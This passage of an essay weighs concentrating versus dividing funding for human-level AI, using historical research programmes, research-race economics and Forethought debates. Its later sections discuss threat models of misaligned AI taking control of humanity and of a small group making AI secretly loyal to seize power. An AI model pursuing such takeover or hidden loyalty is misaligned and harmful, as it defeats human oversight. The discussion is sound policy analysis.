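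All this evidence comes from comparing similar candidates. Successive halving needs a single score for every candidate, and researchers who train language models on the same text have one. SPRIND's jury has to compare a world model for robots with a model trained on the settings of other networks, and no common score would be fair to both. Philipp Herzig, a juror, suggests in SPRIND's *Interview Philipp Herzig* that an approach could be judged by whether it matches today's leading models on core tasks with 10 to 100 times less computing power. But that standard suits approaches that do the same tasks as language models, and the competition is meant to find other approaches.

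One precaution is to keep more than one candidate until the tests are large enough to trust. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how many times a network should train on the same text when text is scarce. The best number for a small network can be wrong for a larger one, so the researchers use small runs only to narrow the choice to three, then train larger networks to decide. This works if the right answer ranks near the top in the small runs. It wouldn't save an approach that did badly in every early comparison, as many researchers believed neural networks had before 2012.

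## What past research programmes show

Governments have faced similar choices about whether to concentrate or divide research money. The United States paid for several routes to the atomic bomb at once, while Japan built a national computing project around one central institute and one style of programming. Nobody ran a controlled experiment comparing one team with many on the same budget, but the records show how often experts misjudged the options at the start and where the solution that worked came from.

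| Programme | Money | Who did the work | Approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $2 billion | Many sites under one authority | Several ways to make bomb material, two main bomb designs | Both designs worked |
| Speech Understanding Research, 1971–76 | $15 million | Five main groups | Several | One system clearly met the target |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982–93 | ¥54 billion | One central institute | One | Working computers, little commercial use |
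| Neural networks before 2012 | Mostly small grants | Scattered groups | One that most funders neglected | The basis of today's leading AI |
| Fusion power, since the 1950s | Tens of billions of dollars | National laboratories, then also one huge international project | Many, later mostly one | No power station yet |

### The Manhattan Project

In May 1942 American officials had five possible ways of making the explosive material for an atomic bomb. Some would extract uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Others would make plutonium, which had been discovered only the year before. Scherer reports that officials expected each method to cost about $100 million.

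All five methods looked equally promising. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a letter from James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, who expected unforeseen delays to make some methods six months or a year slower than others. He warned that if the officials dropped two or three, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

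The ranking of uranium enrichment methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. According to Scherer, the favourites in December 1941 were gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a fine barrier, and the centrifuge, which spins it. The centrifuge proved too difficult to develop in the time available, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942. It later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

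In October 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked scientists how accurately they knew how much material a bomb would need. They said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He decided to spend money to save time, so if the project had one good method and one promising method, it should build both.

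Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, also pursued more than one bomb design. Its first choice was the gun design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides.

By the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project had problems with both plutonium and uranium. Atoms in the first reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample, so a gun-type plutonium bomb would go off too early and fizzle. This left the project without a working design for a plutonium bomb. The gun design would still work with uranium, but none of the separation methods was enriching uranium enough.

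Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, moved most of the laboratory onto implosion within two weeks. He also suggested using thermal diffusion, a separation method that the project had discarded at the start as less promising. It would enrich uranium only slightly, but it could give the other plants better material to start from. By April 1945 managers had confirmed that it was best to pass the uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima that August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

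Lenfle points out that the usual theory of parallel research, including Nelson's, treats the approaches as rivals and is about when to pick the best one. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's managers instead combined methods that had each been disappointing alone. Suppose three methods each have an independent 30% chance of doing a whole job. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If there is also a 50% chance that the three could do the job together when none can do it alone, the total rises to 83%.

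The methods were unusually easy to combine because they all produced the same material, uranium, at different levels of enrichment. Two AI laboratories with different kinds of model usually couldn't combine them as easily.

Lenfle also thinks the project needed powerful central management, because somebody had to understand all the methods and be able to move people and money between them. That is an argument for one project with many approaches. Thermal diffusion complicates this argument, because Philip Abelson had been developing the method independently for the Navy. If the Manhattan Project had controlled all American research on uranium, it might have shut down his work, which later rescued the project.

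The Manhattan Project is poor evidence about how to divide a fixed budget. Groves had almost unlimited resources and rarely had to cut funding for one method to pay for another. The five cost estimates of May 1942 add up to $500 million, while the whole project, including bomb design, cost $2 billion. A funder with a firm limit might have had to drop methods in 1942 or 1943, when their ranking was still changing.

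### Five groups and one speech target

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, divided a modest budget among competing groups. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to developing computer systems that could understand continuous speech. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the research institute SRI, and the companies SDC and BBN. An equal split would have given each group about $3 million over five years.

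Their shared target was a system that could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary from many speakers, misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences, and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give these results for 1976 in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*.

| System | Built by | Sentences misunderstood | Possible next words, on average | Instructions per second of speech |
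|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | 33 | 28 million |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 33 or 46 | 85 million |
| HWIM | BBN | 56% | 196 | 500 million |
| SDC's system | SDC | 76% | 105 | 92 million |

Only Harpy clearly met the target, but the tests differed between systems. BBN's system had to choose among an average of 196 possible next words, and Harpy among only 33. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, add that Harpy had been debugged and tuned much more than the other systems. According to the National Research Council's history, a joint system from SRI and SDC was never tested, which doesn't fit the SDC figures in the table.

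Harpy came from two earlier systems at the same university. Reddy explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that his group built several systems it expected to throw away, because it couldn't judge each design choice separately. There were 10 to 15 choices with 3 to 10 options each, which he estimates gave between a million and a hundred million possible designs.

The first of these systems, Hearsay-I, explored its most promising guess about a sentence before the others. The second, Dragon, combined its knowledge of sounds, words and grammar in one large network and searched every path through it. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower. Harpy used a single network like Dragon's, but at each step it kept only the paths that were close to the best. This made it fast and accurate.

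So the variety that produced the winning system, Harpy, was inside one group. DARPA still had a reason to fund five groups, since nobody knew in 1971 which one would build it. But the programme doesn't show that five competing groups were better than one group with five times the money, which could have built and discarded more systems.

DARPA hadn't settled the details of the competition's tests at the start, and some of its own managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA cancelled a planned second five years. When it resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand. Every group then quickly adopted whatever worked best, although this may also have narrowed the range of approaches.

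The 1976 results were also a poor guide to which ideas would last. James Baker had built Dragon using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that differed from most AI research at Carnegie Mellon. Harpy left out Dragon's probabilities for moving from one part of the network to the next. But Baker and his wife, Janet, continued working on statistical methods at IBM and then founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and it became the leading product of its kind. A funder who had kept only the winning design, Harpy, in 1976 might have dropped the part of Dragon that mattered most twenty years later.

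### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. The ministry set up a central institute for the project, called ICOT. Its planners had settled on logic programming after more than a hundred meetings. In logic programming, a programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them.

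Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, cites the computer scientist Koichi Furukawa as saying the ministry spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second and nearly 25 billion on the last, which included an extra year. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and says the project employed around 100 young engineers.

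The researchers changed course within their approach. Their first language, Prolog, had no good way to run many steps at once, so they designed a new one. They also built five models of parallel computer, one of them with 512 processors, according to *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page by the Information Processing Society of Japan. All five were made for logic programs, so having several designs protected the project somewhat against a hardware mistake but not against the possibility that few people would want such a computer.

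The original goal was a machine with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. Furukawa's figures suggest that the 512-processor machine reached roughly the bottom of that range. The bigger problem was that much of the software ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, and a follow-on project had to spend two years adapting it for ordinary computers.

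Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that the project's economic impact so far was "probably close to zero". He thought it was too early to judge basic research that way and that the impact might eventually be enormous. He also credited the project with training hundreds of young researchers and prompting rival programmes in the United States and Europe.

The United States had many AI companies rather than a single institute, but they had similar trouble because they had invested in the same approach. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The National Research Council counts 30 main contractors for the programme's software and AI work. The programme also attracted private investors and many new companies. Some sold expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, while others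 made expensive computers designed to run the AI language LISP. When cheaper general-purpose workstations improved, the market for LISP machines collapsed, and doubts about expert systems grew.

The Fifth Generation project is therefore better evidence against relying on one approach than against having one institute. Even that evidence is limited, because human-level AI wasn't the project's stated goal and a more varied programme probably couldn't have reached it on 1980s computers either.

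### Neural networks on small grants

Neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems, received little money for decades while funders spent heavily on other approaches. According to the National Research Council, US federal agencies spent about $1.05 billion on AI research between 1984 and 1988, with the annual total rising from $106 million to $274 million. That five-year total was two and a half times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project over eleven years.

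The federal totals don't show how much went to neural networks, but the Strategic Computing Program emphasized expert systems, speech, language, vision and faster computers. Researchers who stayed with neural networks relied mostly on university grants and a few interested companies. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It brought together researchers who still believed in the approach, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

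In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for computer games. Its five best guesses left out the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Small grants kept the approach going but didn't pay for everything it needed. The contest's organisers had collected more than a million labelled photographs, and people who bought computer games had in effect paid to develop the chips. A much larger grant in 1985 might not have brought the result forward by many years, because neither the labelled photographs nor the chips existed yet.

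People also remember this neglected approach because it succeeded. Suppose a funder gives small grants to 30 neglected approaches, each with an independent 1 in 30 chance of success. There is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and if one does, people will ask why it didn't get more money. But each approach was unlikely to succeed when the funder chose it, so putting the whole budget into any one of them might have been a mistake.

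Small grants to all 30 could still be worthwhile because they cost so little. The $417 million Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project would have paid for about 40 groups at $1 million a year for ten years. Small grants would suit a funder who expects to raise more money once one group gets a striking result.

### The dispute over fusion

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that centralising a field can slow it badly, and his example is fusion, the attempt to produce energy by joining light atoms together. He doesn't count the Manhattan Project as evidence for centralising. In his view hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it, so it shows only that a project is better than no project. (Britain did have a bomb programme, but a much smaller one.)

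Wentworth says that in the 1960s there were many fusion projects and people were learning quickly. Then one faction won most of the government money for about half a century. Its plan was to build ever larger tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnets to hold extremely hot gas in place. He thinks there are probably much better designs that don't need to be so large, and that nobody discovered them because the tokamak's supporters had the money. He doesn't think today's fusion start-ups disprove this, because new materials let them follow the same plan on a private budget.

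A critic replied that the real limits were magnets, electronics and manufacturing. If fusion was always going to need expensive machines, governments could afford only a few, and the difficulty caused the concentration rather than the reverse.

The early history mostly supports the critic. Tokamaks became popular after Soviet physicists reported unusually good results in 1968. A British team took a laser to Moscow to measure the temperature of the gas, and confirmed the results in 1969. Because of this measurement, physicists at Princeton's fusion laboratory changed their minds and rebuilt their main machine, a rival design called a stellarator, as a tokamak.

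Progress didn't slow sharply straight away, either. Physicists judge fusion machines by multiplying the density of the hot gas, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. The best tokamaks improved on that measure more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In 1997 the European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

Later events support Wentworth's view more strongly. Much of the world's effort went into ITER, a single international tokamak, whose managers announced in 2024 that research would not begin until 2034. Alternatives had also lost funding for reasons other than bad results. The United States spent $372 million on a large fusion machine of another type at its Livermore laboratory, then closed it in 1986 before it had run any experiments.

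Another alternative did better because it had a different source of money. In December 2022 Livermore's laser, which the government pays for mainly to study nuclear weapons, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser light had put in. No tokamak had managed the equivalent. But the laser used about a hundred times as much electrical energy as the fusion reaction released, so it was still far from working as a power station.

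Materials mattered too. For a tokamak of a given size, fusion power can rise with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so magnets twice as strong could give up to 16 times the power. Physicists didn't discover the superconductors that make such magnets practical until 1986, and manufacturers then needed decades to turn them into usable tape.

The history of fusion doesn't show that concentration caused the delay, since American budgets also fell after the early 1980s and the machines were getting harder to build. But it does show how a field can lose the evidence it would need to find out, because once Livermore's machine had closed, nobody could learn whether it would have worked.

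### How human-level AI compares

These five cases are all famous, so they may not be representative of research programmes in general. Lenfle picked the Manhattan Project partly because it was already the standard example of parallel research. Scherer believes the best-known cases are fairly typical but says there is no systematic evidence on how widely funders use the strategy. The same caution applies to the COVID-19 vaccines and to OpenAI's success against Google Brain.

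The cases also differ in how much people understood before they spent the money. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done the hard scientific work before 1942. The remaining problem was difficult but clear, and the first test explosion showed whether they had solved it. Lenfle stresses how little the project's leaders knew. The two accounts are compatible, because physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible but did not know which factory or bomb design would work.

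Thórisson makes a stronger version of the argument in *Laughable Madness*, a response to a US commission that called in November 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. He compares the proposal to a crash programme for alchemy in the 1100s, on the grounds that there is no proper theory of intelligence. His objection would apply to any large investment in present methods, whether the money went to one laboratory or ten.

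But engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat, and language models have become far more capable since 2024 without an agreed theory of intelligence. Human brains also show that general intelligence is physically possible. Still, AI researchers have weaker reason than the physicists had to think that their present route will get them to their goal. They can predict how a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but not whether that will be enough for human-level AI.

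If current methods are enough to reach human-level AI, the field in 2026 looks fairly like the Manhattan Project in 1942, because the principle is known and an enormous engineering job remains. Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in recent prices and doubted that anyone would concentrate such a sum on AI, but OpenAI alone has committed more than that to compute for 2026. A funder in this position would want several engineering routes and managers who could move money between them.

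If present methods aren't enough, the leading laboratories look more like the Fifth Generation project or the makers of LISP machines, because many organisations depend on one idea. One important difference is that language models already have paying customers, while ICOT's computers had almost none. But customers want useful products, and even a very useful product may not be a step towards human-level AI.

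The new laboratories working on alternatives are not much like neural-network research before 2012, because investors already back them heavily. A closer equivalent would be an approach that hardly any investor will support and that a few researchers can test cheaply. A divided budget can easily include such approaches. But if testing an approach properly takes a huge training run, its supporters are like the physicists at Livermore, who needed hundreds of millions of dollars before they could find out anything.

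Progress is hard to test in speech research, as it is in AI. DARPA's speech groups had a numerical target and still disagreed about whether anyone had met it. Human-level AI has no agreed target, so a funder who divides the money should decide in advance what would count as progress, while allowing for approaches that first improve on a different measure.

Only the speech programme clearly started with a fixed sum to divide, and even there the researchers lost their next five years of funding because of a disputed test. The Manhattan Project's costs grew with its difficulties, and Japan's project led other governments to start their own programmes.

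## What changes when the number of projects affects the budget

The rival programmes that followed Japan's Fifth Generation project increased the world's total spending on AI. The calculations for a fixed budget leave out this effect. A new project may bring in its own investors, and it may lead existing laboratories to spend more or less.

A funder can separate these effects from the effect of dividing a fixed sum by comparing the options twice, first with the same total and then with the total each would actually raise. On the squared curve from the basic calculation, one project has a better chance than two with the same total, but two would match it if having two raised the total from 100 to 141. On the curve with a minimum cost of 20, two projects have the better chance with the same total, and a single project would need 140 to match them.

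In both examples, about 40% more money makes up for dividing it in a worse way. Budget changes of that size are realistic, since OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget between 2025 and 2026.

### Free entry and duplicated research

When any company can join a race, nobody chooses the number of projects. The economist Pankaj Tandon argued in 1983 that free entry can lead to too much duplicated research. A firm that joins counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, even though part of that chance is taken from its rivals.

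Suppose each project costs $500 million and has an independent 10% chance of success. The successful firms share a prize of $10 billion, which is also what a success is worth to society. A seventh project adds 5.3 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. That increase is worth $530 million, which is more than the project costs, but an eighth project would add less than its cost. Firms will nevertheless keep entering until there are 16, because each of the 16 can still expect to win $509 million.

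The extra nine projects cost $4.5 billion and add only about $2.9 billion in expected value, which an economist would call wasteful, but they raise the chance of success from 52% to 81%. Someone who only wants human-level AI and isn't paying for the extra projects should favor them. It is also possible for too few projects to enter. If a success were worth $30 billion to society and the firms still shared only $10 billion, the best number of projects would be 18, two more than would enter.

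Competition also affects which problems get funded. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that firms in a competitive market put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon. The loss can be so large that all the research together is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem solved. If AI companies behave this way, much of the money that new rivals bring will go to whichever approach already looks most profitable.

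According to Letina's *The road not taken* (2016), a merger reduces duplicated research but also the variety of projects that firms develop, while more intense competition increases variety. A funder who owned both of Dasgupta and Maskin's firms would want them to try different approaches, but Letina's result suggests that a merged company seeking profit might try fewer.

### More rivals, less effort

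Adding competitors can also make each one work less hard, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Some economic models put the ideal number of contestants at two. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the effect with records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and TopCoder put them in virtual rooms of up to 20 people who competed mainly with each other.

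Every room in a round got the same problems, but the number of people varied, partly because some who had signed up didn't show up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem, after adjusting for the competitors' skill ratings. They had 9,661 results on 645 problems, and nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people.

Boudreau and colleagues also separated problems that drew on one area of knowledge, such as geometry, from problems that combined several. The single-area problems usually had a standard solution method. The researchers used the combined problems, which were less predictable, to represent uncertain research. One of these combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who looked at it solved it.

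| Change in score for each extra competitor | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Five extra competitors lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by around 8%. The best score in a room hardly changed overall, because the larger group's greater chance of an exceptional solution made up for the lower effort. On uncertain problems the best score rose slightly, by 2.2 points. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but judging by the margins of error, the gain itself might be due to chance.

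Boudreau and colleagues inferred effort from the scores rather than measuring it directly. Their results also can't show what happens when a field grows from one laboratory to two, or from two to five, since even the smaller rooms had many competitors.

The comparison with AI is also loose because a programmer in a 75-minute contest can only change how hard they try, while a laboratory with a new rival can ask its investors for more money. Even so, the result fits Loury's model, in which each firm invests less as rivals enter but the first discovery still comes sooner. Extra competitors probably do more good than harm if human-level AI needs an idea that nobody can foresee, but they may do more harm if it needs good execution of a known method.

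### What merging the Western projects would do

In an essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether there should be a single Western AGI project, created either by merging the existing projects or by closing all but the leading one. They expect pooled compute to speed up the work, but think bureaucracy and reduced innovation could slow it down. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. They leave open whether a single project would be faster overall.

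China might instead speed up its work, perhaps by merging its own projects. Hadshar and Davidson treat this as a reason to doubt that merging Western projects would increase the American lead. But if the question is only whether anyone reaches human-level AI, more Chinese spending adds to the total budget. A Western merger could therefore slow the West down and still make the first success come sooner.

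Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that if AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. One commenter on Forethought's essay, who admitted to guessing, objected that competition between similar AI models pushes prices down towards the cost of running them. The commenter argued that a single project could charge far more, and could pay its researchers less because they couldn't leave for a rival, so it might reach AGI sooner.

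That depends on the project spending its profits on research, and a project without rivals has less reason to hurry. A co-author replied that such a project might sell weaker models at a high mark-up and keep its best ones for itself. Using those best models to do AI research could still speed up its progress.

In the same discussion, John Wentworth, whose example was fusion, made the much stronger claim that merging "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". He wrote that this was the most important consideration and that the essay had missed it. One commenter thought he was very likely right, because bureaucracy slows things down. Another guessed that a central project would get more resources and so reach a given level of ability sooner, despite the bureaucracy. A third pointed out that a central project could stop to investigate a worrying result, which makes its speed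 hard to predict.

Nobody in the discussion estimated how much bureaucracy would slow a merged project, but the slowdown that would cancel the gain from merging can be calculated. By the earlier estimates, pooling the leading laboratories' compute would bring a one-off gain of five to nine months, while bureaucracy slows a project for as long as the work lasts. If human-level AI is two years away without a merger, the merged project would have to work 21% to 38% more slowly to lose the whole gain. If it is ten years away, a slowdown of 4% to 8% would be enough.

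So Wentworth is more likely to be right if human-level AI is still distant. His claim is also about merging projects, not government spending. One commenter expected that a "Manhattan Project" for AI would in practice mean light government involvement and more money for the existing race, and thought this would be the fastest route.

### MacAskill's international project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project that would change both the number of projects and the budget. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He bases the project on Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

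The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

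The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise carry out. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs of that size would happen about 8 or 17 months earlier, respectively. Some of this gain would come from new money rather than the merger. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks governments could help by ordering chips years ahead and commissioning power stations.

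MacAskill says this would speed up AI development, which he considers a drawback. He accepts it because the project would have more control over when to stop and start. He wants the project to be able to slow down once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, when he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. A project that used this power often might miss a deadline that uncontrolled competitors would have met. Other drawbacks he lists are more bureaucracy than a purely American project would have and less innovation than private companies would produce.

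His design would still allow some independent research. Member countries would need the project's approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit that could change over time. The limit is about twice the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known. Small laboratories could therefore keep looking for new methods, but they would need permission to test them at full scale.

### Each project as another draw

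A higher chance of reaching human-level AI is not necessarily better. Another commenter on Forethought's essay compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are safe systems and others are misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The commenter thought that a single misaligned system could be catastrophic, because it is easier to destroy or take control of humanity than to protect it, and that getting a safe system a few months earlier wouldn't help much. The commenter concluded that people should make each AGI more likely to be safe and build as few as they can.

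The mathematics supports part of this argument. Suppose each successful project has an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous system. On the curve where hazard is proportional to money, one project and ten projects with the same total budget both have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one dangerous system is 3.2% with one project and 4.7% with ten, because several of the ten can succeed, and each extra success is redundant but adds another chance of danger.

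This calculation assumes that a project draws only once, but a single laboratory that releases a more powerful model every few months also draws repeatedly. The commenter wanted a central project that would inspect each system carefully and use the safe ones for safety research before building another. Many projects could also race each other, which might lead them to cut corners and so raise the 5% risk.

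It also assumes that a safe system can't protect people from a dangerous one. If the first success determined the outcome, good or bad, the risk would be 3.2% whether there were one project or ten. A co-author of the essay argued that one responsible laboratory could change everyone's prospects by finding and sharing a way to make AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence that the usual training methods lead to AI that seeks power. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

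Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. He thought that for the next few years a good laboratory could help more than a bad one could harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

Funding only one project doesn't guarantee only one attempt to build AGI. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a 2020 essay, warned that large AI organisations weren't well equipped to keep their software secret from determined and well-funded thieves. If individuals could also afford much more compute, and unsafe AGI were much easier to build than safe AGI, a great many people might be able to cause a catastrophe.

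The commenter who proposed the urn thought several projects would make theft more likely. If thieves had a 50% chance against a single project and a 33% chance against each of three, they would have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. A co-author expected that the American government could protect two to five projects well.

### The danger of a single project

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. With no rival project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall behind it. A small group could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to itself, and perhaps use it to seize permanent control of a country.

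A government could try to limit the project's power, for example by letting private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the government could later reverse that policy, and a very powerful project might ignore it. Competing companies have to offer good products to survive, and that pressure is harder to remove.

One critic replied that this danger matters only if people stay in control of the AI. If misaligned AI takes over, it hardly matters how many companies shared power beforehand. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at less than 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many others' estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project.

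People can favour many projects and still take the risks seriously. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* defends a world with several powerful AI actors, but warns that dangerous biotechnology and cyberattack tools could spread widely in such a world, and that any of the actors might attempt a takeover at any time.

### Same probabilities, opposite decisions

On the square-root curve, dividing the money greatly improves the chance of success. The table is based on the same 5% risk for each successful project and the assumption that one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster.

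| | One project | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 63% | 96% |
| At least one dangerous system | 3% | 13% |
| Success without a dangerous system | 60% | 83% |

Moving from one project to ten adds 23 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and about 10 to the chance of a disaster. For a funder who accepts the numbers in the table, the best choice depends on how bad they think a disaster would be compared with how good a safe success would be. They should fund ten projects if they think a disaster would be less than about 2.4 times as bad as a safe success would be good, and one project if they think it would be between about 2.4 and 19 times as bad. Above 19 times, they should fund no projects, if that would really prevent the research.

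The danger of concentrated power can change the choice again. Suppose a single project that succeeds safely has a 15% chance of letting a small group seize permanent control, and competition between ten projects would prevent this. With one project, the total chance of disaster is then 12%, close to the 13% with ten, and the chance of a good outcome falls to 51%. The funder who chose a single project should now choose ten.

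People in this debate divide in a similar way. Wentworth expects merging to slow AI down, and the co-author who answered him counted this in favour of merging, because it would leave more time to make AI safe. The co-author called that position reasonable but didn't want bureaucracy and incompetence to cause the delay. MacAskill and his Forethought colleagues Hadshar and Davidson list much the same advantages and drawbacks of centralising, but he tentatively favours an international project, while they lean against a single Western one.
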